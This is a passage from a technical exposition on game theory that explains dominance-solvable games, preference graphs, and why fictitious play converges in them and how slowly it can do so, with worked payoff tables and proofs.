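| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In both games, T is better for the row player against either column, and the column player prefers L against T and R against B. Both therefore have the single dominance graph and the solution (T, L).

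If a strict game is itself both zero-sum and a potential game, both players have a dominant strategy and elimination takes one round. Going once around any 2×2 subgame must leave the potential unchanged, which in the notation above forces *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*. The row player's advantage from choosing one row over another is therefore the same in every column, and likewise for the column player. The corollary has a weaker conclusion but covers far more games, because it only requires the arrows to match.

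### Paths to the solution

The 2×2 condition is sufficient for dominance solvability but not necessary. In every dominance-solvable game, even when domination by mixed strategies is allowed, the graph has a path of improving moves from each profile to the solution.

A game is weakly acyclic if such a path always leads to some pure equilibrium. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) includes dominance-solvable games in this class. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) proves the result for a looser kind of elimination, which removes any strategy that is not a best response to any combination of the other players' pure strategies. This covers strict dominance by mixed strategies, because a strategy dominated in this way is never a best response.

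Milchtaich's short proof, applied to dominance-solvable games, shows that a sequence of best-response switches leads from any profile to the solution. A strategy's height is the number of elimination rounds it survives. In any profile other than the solution, some player's strategy has the lowest height, *k*, and is eliminated in round *k* + 1. The other players' strategies all survive at least *k* rounds, so they are still present in that round, and the eliminated strategy is therefore not a best response to them. A best response to them survives the round, so its height is greater than *k*. Switching to it raises the profile's total height. The total cannot rise forever, so repeating this step reaches the solution.

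In the 2×3 game, the heights are 0 for R, 1 for B, 2 for L, and 3 for T and C. Starting from (B, R), the column player has the lower strategy and switches to L. The row player then switches from B to T, and the column player from L to C. Along the path (B, R) → (B, L) → (T, L) → (T, C), the total height rises from 1 to 3, then to 5, then to 6.

The same graph also contains the Matching Pennies cycle, so players who accept any improvement could cycle forever, but they would have to keep passing up the best improvement available. At (T, L), for example, the column player would have to choose R for a payoff of 1 when C gives 2. In a dominance-solvable game with two players, moves to best responses can never form a cycle. Both players would have to move during the cycle, and each strategy they moved to would be a best response to one of the other player's strategies in the cycle. By the argument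 above, a strategy with the lowest height in the cycle could not be such a best response. With three players a cycle is possible, because two of them can keep responding to each other's moves while the third stays at a dominated strategy that sustains the cycle.

The path condition can prove that a game is unsolvable even when it has exactly one pure equilibrium. In the version of matching pennies with the extra strategy Edge, both players get −1 if either chooses Edge, and the only pure equilibrium is for both to choose it. But no improving path leads there from the ordinary matching pennies profiles, because the loser already gets −1 and gains nothing by switching to Edge. Strict improvements from those profiles only lead around the cycle. Strict elimination therefore cannot solve the game, even if we allow dominance by mixed strategies.

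However, many games that satisfy the path condition are unsolvable. Coordination does, because it only requires a path to some equilibrium unless we also insist on a single sink. Even with a single sink, elimination may have nowhere to start. Suppose that two people can play matching pennies for a stake of 2, and either may stay out. A player who stays out alone receives 1 from the other, and nobody pays if both stay out. The row player's payoffs are:

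| | Out | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Heads** | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Tails** | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to stay out, and two improving moves lead there from any profile in which both play. The loser leaves first, getting 1 instead of −2, and the other player then leaves to avoid losing 1. Yet each strategy is a best response to some choice by the opponent, so none is dominated.

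Fabrikant and colleagues also prove that a game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium. With two players and no ties, the 2×2 theorem implies that such a game is also dominance-solvable, because the condition rules out the graphs of Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, and Coordination, which has two. The example of three people in a circle is why the result for any number of players guarantees only an improving path to a pure equilibrium.

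### What depends on the size of payoffs

An unweighted preference graph settles pure dominance solvability completely, but it does not always settle dominance solvability. Take the 3×2 game that introduced mixed dominance, and raise the row player's payoffs from M from 1 to 2:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

M is still second-best in both columns, so the arrows do not change. But M is no longer dominated by any mixture, so elimination cannot start. Besides (T, L), the game now has two mixed equilibria. In one, the row player mixes T and M evenly and the column player chooses L with probability 2/3. In the other, the row player mixes M and B evenly and the column player chooses L with probability 1/3. Any payoff for M strictly between 0 and 3 gives the same graph, but the game is solvable only if that payoff is below 3/2.

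How much can the arrows determine? For a strict graph, the answer depends on two kinds of elimination that use only the arrows:

- If pure dominance solves the game, it is dominance-solvable whatever the payoffs.
- If pure dominance does not solve it, but deleting strategies that are never best responses to pure strategies leaves one profile, the game is solvable for some payoffs and not for others.
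- If this looser deletion leaves more than one profile, the game is never solvable.

A game of the second kind becomes solvable if a player's best choice against each combination of the others' strategies has a very large payoff and every other choice has a very small one. An even mixture of the player's remaining strategies then includes a best response to whatever the others do, so it strictly dominates every strategy that is never a best response. Very skewed random payoffs made large two-row games easier to solve for the same reason.

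We can make the game unsolvable by choosing payoffs so that each step down in a player's ranking reduces the payoff by much more than all the steps above it combined. If no pure strategy dominates *s*, the most probable strategy in any mixture does worse than *s* against at least one combination of the opponents' strategies. When each drop in payoff is large enough relative to those above it, this loss exceeds any gain from the rest of the mixture, so the mixture does not dominate *s* either. Elimination with mixtures then removes exactly the same strategies as elimination with pure strategies.

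For strict games with two rows and three columns, we can count every case:

| Graph | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2×2 subgame is solvable | 132 | 45.8% |
| Purely dominance-solvable, with a Matching Pennies or Coordination subgame | 48 | 16.7% |
| Solvable for some payoffs only | 12 | 4.2% |
| Never solvable | 96 | 33.3% |

When mixed strategies may dominate, only one preference graph in 24 does not determine whether a game this small is dominance-solvable. With payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of the games with these graphs are solvable. Allowing mixed strategies to dominate therefore raises the share of solvable games only slightly, from 62.5% to 64.6%.

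Adding numbers to the arrows removes the ambiguity. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give each arrow a weight equal to the difference between the player's payoffs at its two ends. A mixture dominates a strategy if its average advantage over that strategy is positive whatever the other players do, and this average can be computed from the weights. The weighted graph is therefore enough to test for mixed dominance, even though it doesn't determine the payoffs.

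An ordering that also compares payoffs in different rows and columns can sometimes show, without any weights, that a strategy is useless. Shapley describes a class of 3×3 zero-sum games, all with payoffs in the same order, in which optimal play never uses the third row although no single row dominates it. If the 2×2 game in the upper left corner has a high enough value, a mixture of the first two rows dominates the third. If its value is low enough, the column player can drop the third column, and then the row player can drop the third row. At least one of these conditions always holds, but which one depends on the exact payoffs.

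### Cycles and connected graphs

Preference graphs can also be used without deleting strategies, by finding their sink equilibria. A set of profiles is strongly connected if each can be reached from every other by following arrows. *What preferences can* (2026) defines a sink equilibrium as a maximal strongly connected set that no arrow leaves. All four profiles of Matching Pennies form one sink equilibrium, while Coordination has two, each a single profile. In a dominance-solvable game, the improving paths all lead to the solution and no arrow leaves it, so the solution is the only sink equilibrium.

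In other games, a sink equilibrium can include strategies that elimination removes. In this 2×3 game, all six profiles are strongly connected even though one column dominates another:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

Y dominates Z, but the preference graph is still strongly connected. Arrows lead from (U, X) to (D, X), then to (D, Z), (U, Z), (U, Y) and back to (U, X). The remaining profile, (D, Y), has an arrow from (D, X) and another to (U, Y). The path passes through Z because switching from X to Z raises the column player's payoff against D from 1 to 2, although Y would give 3. After we delete Z, the other four profiles form Matching Pennies. A strongly connected graph can therefore include dominated strategies, so eliminating them before looking for sink equilibria is worthwhile.

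The shortest possible cycle of strict improvements has length four, and in a two-player game such a cycle is always a Matching Pennies subgame. Longer cycles can occur without any of these short ones. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that Shapley's 3×3 game, in which fictitious play fails to converge, has the smallest two-player graph whose sink equilibrium is a longer cycle. Of its nine 2×2 subgames, six have the single-dominance graph and three are Coordination. Each subgame has a pure equilibrium but the whole game has none, so Shapley's theorem about saddlepoints does not extend to games that are not zero-sum. The general theorem has to exclude Coordination subgames as well as Matching Pennies.

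## Why must fictitious play converge in these games?

In fictitious play, players respond to the whole record of past choices, in which choices that nobody would make any more count as much as the latest ones. Play converges in a dominance-solvable game because these outdated choices make up an ever smaller share of the record, and a small enough share cannot overturn the payoff advantage of a strictly dominant strategy. This argument is needed because the existence of an improving path from every profile to the solution does not by itself prove that players will follow it.

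### Ten periods of the 2×3 game

These are the payoffs of the game from the first section, whose solution is (T, C):

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Each player can keep a running total for each strategy instead of working out frequencies. The total is the payoff the strategy would have earned if the player had chosen it in every period so far. Dividing the totals by the number of periods gives the expected payoffs against the observed frequencies, so the strategy with the highest total is the best response.

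Suppose that the players start at (B, R), as far from the solution as possible, and that a player whose best strategies tie repeats their last choice if it is among them. The totals after each period are:

| Period | Choices | T | B | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, R) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (B, L) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (B, L) | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (B, L) | 3 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
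| 5 | (T, L) | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | (T, L) | 5 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | (T, L) | 6 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | (T, L) | 7 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 | (T, L) | 8 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | (T, C) | 9 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 6 |

The column player drops R at once, because C always earns 1 more. The row player keeps choosing B for three more periods, because B earned 2 against R in period 1. T gains 1 on B each time the column player chooses L, so the totals tie after period 3, T leads after period 4, and the row player switches to T in period 5. By then L leads C by 8. That lead shrinks by 2 each time the row player chooses T, so the column player switches to C in period 10. From then on, T gains 1 per period on B, and C gains 2 on L and 1 on R, so neither player switches again.

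The players take the same path as in the previous section, (B, R) → (B, L) → (T, L) → (T, C), but they spend three periods at (B, L) and five at (T, L). They abandon R first, then B, then L, which is the order in which elimination deletes these strategies.

With the same rule for ties, the other starting profiles lead to the solution sooner:

| Choices in period 1 | Period from which the players always choose (T, C) |
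|---|---|
| (T, C) | 1 |
| (T, L) | 2 |
| (B, L) or (B, C) | 4 |
| (T, R) | 8 |
| (B, R) | 10 |

The tie-breaking rule matters too. If players who start at (B, R) break ties by switching, the row player moves to T in period 4. L's lead is then only 6, and the column player moves to C in period 7.

### How much weight is too little to matter

Let *s* be a strategy that elimination deletes in some round, and let *d* be a pure or mixed strategy that strictly dominates *s* in the game remaining at the start of that round. A combination of the other players' strategies is a surviving profile if all of those strategies are still present at that point, and a deleted profile if an earlier round removed at least one of them. Against every surviving profile, *d* beats *s* by at least some *g* > 0. Against a deleted profile, *d* may do worse than *s*, but by no more than some *M*.

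If a player's belief gives deleted profiles a total weight of *w*, the expected advantage of *d* over *s* is at least

(1 − *w*)*g* − *wM*.

This is positive whenever

*w* < *g* / (*g* + *M*),

so *s* cannot be a best response once deleted profiles have less weight than this threshold.

In the example, T beats B by 1 against L and against C, but loses by 2 against R. The row player is therefore indifferent between T and B when the frequency of R is at the threshold of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. C beats L by 2 against T and loses by 2 against B, so the column player is indifferent between C and L when the frequency of B is 1/2. The row player chose B in four periods, so B's share was 1/2 after eight periods, and the column player stopped choosing L as soon as that share fell below 1/2.

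Suppose the others have chosen deleted strategies in a total of *n* periods and never do so again. The weight of deleted profiles after *t* periods is then at most *n*/*t*, so *s* stops being a best response once *t* exceeds *n*(1 + *M*/*g*). In the example, *n* = 1 for B, which gives *t* > 3, and *n* = 4 for L, which gives *t* > 8.

### The proof

The proof goes through the elimination rounds one at a time, showing for each round that after some period no player chooses any strategy deleted in that round or earlier.

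A strategy eliminated in the first round is strictly dominated, so it is not a best response to any belief, by the easier half of Pearce's lemma. Players can choose any strategy in period 1 but best respond to their beliefs afterwards, so nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy from period 2 onwards.

The later rounds follow by induction. Suppose that from some period on, nobody chooses a strategy deleted in the first *k* rounds. The number of periods in which anybody chose one is then fixed, so the weight of these strategies in the players' beliefs falls towards zero. Each strategy deleted in round *k* + 1 has a threshold above zero, and it is not a best response when that weight is below the threshold. There are finitely many such strategies, so the smallest threshold is also above zero. The weight eventually drops below it and stays there, and from then on nobody chooses a strategy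 deleted in round *k* + 1.

A finite game has finitely many elimination rounds, so after finitely many periods the players choose only strategies that survive elimination. In a dominance-solvable game, only the solution survives, so the frequencies of play converge to it.

The argument holds for any first choices and any tie-breaking rule. Below the threshold, *s* is strictly worse than some other strategy, so it is never tied for best. The argument also holds when several profiles survive elimination. The players then eventually choose only surviving strategies, but they may never settle on one profile.

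In a purely dominance-solvable game, the preference graph therefore determines where fictitious play ends, regardless of the sizes of the payoffs. Those sizes affect *g* and *M*, and so the number of periods it takes to get there, which can be extremely large even in small games.

The argument relies on the game being finite, which guarantees a smallest margin *g* above zero, a largest loss *M* and a last elimination round. With infinitely many strategies, players may approach the solution without ever choosing it. For example, suppose two firms play a Cournot game in which the price is 120 minus total output, and each responds to the average of its rival's past outputs. If both start at 60, they choose 30, 37.5 and 38.75 in the next three periods, then keep approaching 40 without reaching it.

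The players' payoffs converge too. In *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997) prove that a player who follows fictitious play always expects to earn at least as much in the next period as they have earned on average so far, a result they call the Rosy Theorem. Before period 10 of the example, the column player expects 14/9, or about 1.56, after earning an average of 1. In some games the gap between expected and average payoffs never disappears, but Monderer and colleagues show that it does if the share of periods in which the player switches strategy falls to zero. Each player in a dominance-solvable game switches only finitely often, so the gap disappears. After 100 periods, the column player expects 1.96 and has averaged 1.91, and both numbers approach 2, the payoff at the solution.

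### When only a mixture dominates

The proof allows *d* to be a mixed strategy, although players who follow fictitious play never need to randomise. Whenever a mixture does better than *s*, at least one of the pure strategies in it also does better than *s*, though which one may change from one period to the next.

The 3×2 game that introduced mixed dominance shows this:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
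| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

Tossing a coin between T and B dominates M, although neither action does so alone. After *t* periods, the totals for T and B add up to 3*t*, because in each period one of them earns 3 and the other earns 0. The larger total is therefore at least 1.5*t*, while M's total is only *t*.

Suppose the players start at (M, R) and again repeat their last choice when it ties for best. The row player chooses B in periods 2 to 7 and T from period 8 on. The column player chooses R in the first three periods and L from period 4 on. The players therefore reach the solution, (T, L), in period 8. The row player never returns to M because B does better than M in the early periods and T does better than M in the later ones.

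This step assumes that players maximise expected payoffs. If the row player instead judged each strategy by its lowest payoff against the columns seen so far, they would always choose M after seeing both L and R, because T and B can each give a payoff of 0. The column player would then settle on R, the best reply to M, and the two would stay at (M, R). Strategies that are best against every belief are less sensitive to how players evaluate risk. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) covers 2×2 games in which one player has a strategy that is best, by that player's own way of evaluating risk, whatever the frequencies of the opponent's choices. The process converges to a pure equilibrium containing that strategy if the first player chooses it whenever they are indifferent and the other player's evaluations meet a mild condition.

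### Three or more players

A player with several opponents can count their past choices in two ways. The player can count the opponents' joint choices, so that "both heads" and "both tails" are separate entries, or keep a separate count for each opponent and multiply the frequencies, as if the opponents chose independently. Like Fudenberg and Kreps, Monderer and colleagues use joint counts, and they note that Monderer and Shapley used separate ones.

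Fictitious play converges in a dominance-solvable game whether players count their opponents' strategies jointly or separately. With joint counts, the proof needs no changes, since a profile is treated as deleted if it contains a deleted strategy. With separate counts, the weight on deleted profiles is at most the sum of the weights on each opponent's deleted strategies. Each of these weights falls to zero, so the weight on deleted profiles does too.

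In the two-player example, the players stayed at (T, C) once they reached it. Fudenberg and Kreps prove that the same happens at any strict equilibrium in two-player fictitious play. The solution of a dominance-solvable game is always a strict equilibrium. Whatever dominated a deleted strategy did better than it against every remaining profile of the others' strategies, including their solution strategies, so no deleted strategy can be a best reply to the solution.

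With three players and separate counts, however, play can reach the solution and then leave it. Suppose that players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails and earn 1 for tails and 0 for heads, whatever anyone else does. Player 3 chooses between Match, which pays 6 if the other two agree and 0 if they don't, and Safe, which always pays 4. Tails dominates heads for the first two players. Once heads is eliminated, Match beats Safe, so the solution is (tails, tails, Match).

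Let players 1 and 2 both choose heads in period 1. From period 2 onwards they choose tails. Player 3 expects the following payoffs from Match:

| Period | With joint counts | With separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.08 |

With joint counts, player 3 has only seen the other two agree, so player 3 chooses Match from period 2 onwards. With separate counts, player 3 also chooses Match in period 2, so all three players are at the solution. But after observing heads once and tails once from each opponent, player 3 thinks they are as likely to differ as to agree. Player 3 then switches to Safe for three periods and returns to Match for good in period 6.

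### Players who make small errors

The proof still works if players choose strategies that are only nearly best. As the weight of deleted profiles falls, the expected loss from choosing a strategy in the next group to be deleted approaches at least *g*. A player who accepts any strategy within a fixed tolerance of the highest expected payoff therefore eventually stops choosing strategies in that group, as long as the tolerance is smaller than every margin *g*. In the 2×3 game these margins are 1, 1 and 2, so players with a tolerance of 0.5 still end up choosing (T, C) in every period.

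Fudenberg and Kreps define a related condition under which the tolerance may start at any size but must shrink to zero over time. They also consider players who make large mistakes less and less often. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with probability 1/*t* in period *t*, although cooperating is strictly dominated. The expected number of times each player cooperates is about 7.5 in the first 1,000 periods and 14.4 in the first million. This number grows without limit, and with probability 1 the players never stop cooperating for good, but the frequency of cooperation still falls to zero. Both players cooperate in the same period only finitely often, and the expected number of such periods is about 1.6.

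In this example the frequencies converge to the solution, but the choices never fully settle. The same can happen over several elimination rounds, because the induction only requires the weight of deleted strategies to fall below each threshold and stay there, even if players never stop choosing them. Milgrom and Roberts handle occasional experiments in supermodular games by excluding the periods in which they occur, and their bounds on long-run choices hold in the remaining periods.

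### Adaptive learning

Game theorists usually credit the convergence result for fictitious play to John Nachbar, who proved in 1990 that play converges in dominance-solvable games under a class of evolutionary processes. The class includes the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Milgrom and Roberts report that Faruk Gul had already shown in 1988 that, in finite games, a large class of adaptive learning models leads players to choose only rationalizable strategies in the long run.

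The threshold argument requires old choices to lose their influence over time, but it does not require fictitious play's equal weighting of observations. Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, turned this requirement into a general definition, which Hurkens (1994), in *Learning by Forgetful Players*, restates for finite two-player games. A sequence of choices is consistent with adaptive learning if, for every period *t*, eventually every choice is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to strategies the opponent has chosen since *t*. If the opponent stops using a strategy, the player must therefore eventually act as if it no longer existed. The player may assign any probabilities to the strategies still in use.

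Milgrom and Roberts proved that, under this condition, players in any finite game eventually choose only strategies in the surviving set. Suppose that from period *t* onwards everyone chooses strategies that survive *k* elimination rounds. From some later period, every choice is a best response to a belief that opponents play only such strategies. The strategies deleted in round *k* + 1 are not best responses to any such belief, so everyone now chooses strategies that survive *k* + 1 rounds. Repeating this step for each elimination round leads to the surviving set.

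Fictitious play meets the definition even though its beliefs always give some weight to strategies that the opponent abandoned long ago. The definition only requires each choice to be a best response to *some* belief about recent strategies, which need not be the belief that the player holds. Suppose a strategy is not a best response to any such belief. By Pearce's lemma, another strategy, possibly mixed, strictly dominates it against the recent strategies. Once the weight on older strategies is small enough, the dominated strategy is no longer a best response to the full record, so a player following fictitious play will not choose it.

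Fudenberg and Kreps state a similar condition in terms of beliefs. For any period *t* and any small probability, a player must eventually give less than that probability to all the strategies that opponents have not used since *t*. Besides fictitious play, they list three rules that meet it:

- expecting the opponents to repeat their last choices;
- averaging past choices with weights that decline exponentially with age;
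- treating every strategy used at least one per cent of the time as equally likely, and ignoring the rest.

Players may also follow different rules, since the definition applies to each player separately. Starting from (B, R) in the 2×3 game, play reaches (T, C) in period 4 if each player responds to the other's last choice, in period 6 if the row player follows fictitious play and the column player responds to the last choice, and in period 10 if both follow fictitious play. Some well-known learning rules fall outside the definition, and their convergence requires separate arguments.

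The theorem rules out very little in a game with many surviving strategies. Hurkens gives the example of two players who earn 2 each at (T, L), 1 each at (B, R) and nothing otherwise. If they alternate between (T, R) and (B, L), each is responding to the other's last choice, so the sequence is consistent with adaptive learning even though they never coordinate and so earn nothing.

### Why weak dominance is not enough

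If *d* only weakly dominates *s*, it ties with *s* against at least one surviving profile. The margin *g* and the threshold are then both zero. The others may play that profile forever, and then the player never has a reason to abandon *s*.

In this entry game, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the firm already there decides how to respond:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
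| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Accommodate weakly dominates Fight because the established firm gets 1 instead of −1 if the other firm enters, and 2 from either strategy if the other firm stays out. Once Fight is removed, In beats Out, so eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves (In, Accommodate). Strict elimination removes nothing because each strategy is a best response to one of the other firm's strategies: Fight to Out, Out to Fight, In to Accommodate, and Accommodate to In.

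Suppose the firms start at (Out, Fight). The potential entrant has seen only Fight, so it stays out. The established firm has seen only Out, so Fight and Accommodate give it the same expected payoff. If it breaks ties in favour of Fight, each firm keeps seeing the same choice from the other, and they stay at (Out, Fight) forever. As Fudenberg and Kreps note, fictitious play can stay at any pure equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule, even when the equilibrium uses weakly dominated strategies.

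A small change would stop the firms from staying at Out and Fight. If the entrant goes in even once, the total for Accommodate rises 2 above the total for Fight. That lead never shrinks, because the two strategies tie whenever the entrant stays out. The established firm accommodates from then on, and the entrant eventually goes in for good. Resolving ties in favour of Accommodate also leads to entry, as the result for 2×2 games in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* implies. So does a slightly higher payoff from Accommodate when the entrant stays out. If the established firm then earned 2.01 from Accommodate and 2 from Fight, Accommodate would strictly dominate Fight, and the firm would stop choosing Fight after period 1. An entrant that repeats its last choice when indifferent would go in from period 4, even if the extra payoff were only a millionth.

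Better tie-breaking does not always help. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (2022) gives this game:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **C** | −10, 0 | −10, 1 |

C is strictly dominated, so no rational row player would choose it. With C deleted, X weakly dominates Y, and A is the best reply to X. Elimination therefore leads to (A, X), where both players get 2. But the paper shows that players can stay at (B, Y), where both get 1, if the row player is initially confident that the column player will choose Y and the column player initially gives C ten times as much weight as A or B. Repeatedly observing B does not make the column player think C is less likely relative to A.

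In fictitious play, a single choice of C is enough to make the column player choose Y forever. Suppose the players start at (C, Y). Y earns the column player 1 against C, while X would have earned 0. The row player has seen only Y and switches to B, against which X and Y both earn 1. The totals for X and Y are 0 and 1 after the first period and 99 and 100 after the hundredth. The weight of C falls towards zero, as it would in any game, but Y stays exactly 1 ahead, so the column player never faces a tie.

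## How long can convergence take?

The threshold argument in the previous section also gives a time by which players stop using each deleted strategy. In a two-player game, these times can be combined to bound how long convergence takes.

### A bound for two players

Recall that *g* is the least that a strategy's dominator gains on it against surviving profiles, and *M* is the most that the dominator loses against deleted ones. If nobody chooses a strategy deleted in the earlier rounds after period *T*, a strategy deleted in the next round can be a best response only while

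*t* ≤ *T*(1 + *M*/*g*).

The record after *t* periods determines the choice in period *t* + 1, so the strategy last appears no later than period *T*(1 + *M*/*g*) + 1.

Strategies deleted in the first round can appear only in period 1. Let *r* be the largest value of 1 + *M*/*g* for any deleted strategy. Strategies deleted in the second round then disappear after period 1 + *r* at the latest, those deleted in the third after period 1 + *r* + *r*², and so on. If elimination takes *K* rounds and *r* is above 1, the players choose only the solution after at most

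1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᴷ⁻¹ = (*r*ᴷ − 1)/(*r* − 1)

periods. The bound therefore grows like (1 + *M*/*g*)ᴷ.

In the 2×3 game from the first section, the deadlines are period 1 for R, period 4 for B and period 9 for L. When play started at (B, R), the players last chose each of these strategies in its deadline period.

Once play has settled, the remaining error in the frequencies shrinks like 1/*t*. It cannot shrink faster, because fictitious play never discards an observation.

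### Waiting a billion periods with three strategies

Brandt and colleagues showed that even two elimination rounds can take extremely long. In their zero-sum game both players have the same three strategies, and *e* is a small positive number. The row player's payoffs are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −1 | −*e* |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | −*e* |
| **a3** | *e* | *e* | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so each elimination round removes the same strategy for both players. Strategy a3 gives a higher payoff than a1 in every column, so the first round removes a1. (Strategy a2 only weakly dominates a1, because both give the same payoff against a3.) In the smaller game, a3's payoff is higher than a2's by *e* in both columns, so the second round removes a2 and the solution is (a3, a3).

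Now let *e* = 2⁻ᵏ and start fictitious play at (a1, a1). Both players have the same totals:

| After period | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *e* |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2*e* |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3*e* |
| *t* | 1 − *t* | 1 | *te* |

Strategy a2 earned 1 against a1 in the first period, and it earns nothing afterwards because both players keep choosing it. Strategy a3 would have earned *e* in every period, so its total payoff matches a2's only after 1/*e* = 2ᵏ periods. With *k* = 30, the players repeat a2 for about a billion periods, which takes 34 years at one period per second.

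The general bound is exact in this example. Players choose a1 only in period 1, so *T* = 1. Strategy a3 earns *g* = *e* more than a2 against the surviving strategies and *M* = 1 − *e* less against a1, so 1 + *M*/*g* = 1/*e* = 2ᵏ. The last period in which the bound allows players to choose a2 is therefore 2ᵏ + 1, and they do choose it then if they break the tie in its favour.

Brandt and colleagues describe this delay as exponential in the size of the game's representation, which here means the number of digits needed to write down the payoffs. Writing 2⁻ᵏ in binary takes about *k* digits, and each further digit doubles the delay. The number of strategies stays at three and the number of elimination rounds at two. The delay grows only in proportion to 1/*e* itself.

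### The same delay with common interests

Their second game has two rows and three columns, and both players always receive the same payoff:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 2 + *e* | 3 |

Strategy b2 dominates b1, then a2 dominates a1, then b3 dominates b2. The solution is (a2, b3), which gives both players 3. If they start at (a1, b1), the column player switches to b2 in period 2. The row player's a1 is then 1 ahead of a2, and that lead shrinks by only *e* per period, so neither player chooses a solution strategy for about 2ᵏ periods. After the row player switches to a2, the column player takes about twice as long to switch to b3, because b2 gained a lead of 2 over b3 in every period the row player chose a1. The players reach the solution after roughly 3 × 2ᵏ periods.

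During the first long wait, each player earns 2 per period instead of 3, although the row player could gain only *e* by switching alone. The game is supermodular with the strategies in the order shown, so supermodularity does not prevent long delays either. Even a 2×2 game can be slow for one player. If we remove b3, b2 still dominates b1, and the row player still takes about 2ᵏ periods to adopt a2.

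Both games rely on a tiny payoff difference. To test whether slow convergence requires one, Brandt and colleagues also constructed symmetric zero-sum games in which every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. These games have 2*k* + 1 strategies, and players can go 2ᵏ periods without choosing any strategy used in equilibrium. With nine strategies, for example, players can choose the first two once each, the third twice, the fourth four times and the fifth eight times, while the only equilibrium mixes the last four.

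Here the delay is exponential in the number of strategies, but elimination does not solve these games, because their only equilibrium is mixed. The delay also depends on how players break ties. In the nine-strategy game, one equilibrium strategy already ties for best after period 1, so a different tie-breaking rule would select it in period 2.

### Many strategies and moderate payoffs

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, found a delay that grows even faster with the number of strategies and does not depend on ties. Both players receive the same payoff, and the positive payoffs form a spiral. The smallest version of interest has four strategies each:

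| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From (D, W), play passes through every positive payoff in ascending order. If players repeat their last choice when it ties for best, they stay at the profiles worth 1 to 6 for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 periods, and reach (B, Y) in period 1,026. Each stay is long because the next strategy has earned nothing so far and gains only 1 per period on the current one, which has been earning throughout the previous two stays.

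The same rule gives about 4.7 million periods with six strategies each and about 110 billion with eight. Panageas and colleagues prove that with *n* strategies each, the wait is at least of order 4ⁿ((*n*/2 − 2)!)⁴. They also show that until play reaches the end of the spiral, the frequencies are not even an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than some small amount by deviating.

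This game is dominance-solvable, but only if mixed strategies may dominate. A mixture of mostly A with a little B and C strictly dominates D. Once D is removed, a mixture of mostly Z with a little X dominates W. Elimination then removes A, Z, C and X in turn. Larger versions are solved in the same way, from the outermost strategies inward. Each round removes one strategy, so the game with *n* strategies per player takes 2*n* − 2 rounds.

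Convergence can take even longer with more players. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which each of *n* players has two strategies and a long path runs through the strategy profiles. Every player's payoff is the step number on the path and 0 off it. The path never passes beside an earlier part of itself, so no player can skip steps by changing only their own strategy, yet it can include a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ profiles. Fictitious play has to follow the path step by step, staying at step *k* for at least (*k* − 1)! periods.

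The total is doubly exponential in the number of players, and it again concerns payoffs, since the players are not near any equilibrium before the end. The payoff table has 2ⁿ cells, so the delay is only singly exponential in the table's size. This game is not dominance-solvable. With more than a few players, every player is indifferent at some profiles away from the path, so no strategy is strictly dominated.

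### Many elimination rounds with fixed payoffs

In the spiral games the largest payoff is 2*n* − 1, so payoffs grow with the number of elimination rounds. No published lower bound for fictitious play appears to cover dominance-solvable games whose payoffs stay fixed as the number of rounds grows. However, a simple game shows that the wait can grow exponentially in *K* even when payoffs are fixed.

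Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *n* or stay out. A player who stays out always gets 1. The column player gets 3 for picking the same number as the row player, and the row player gets 3 for picking a number exactly one higher than the column player's. Otherwise, a player who picks a number gets 0.

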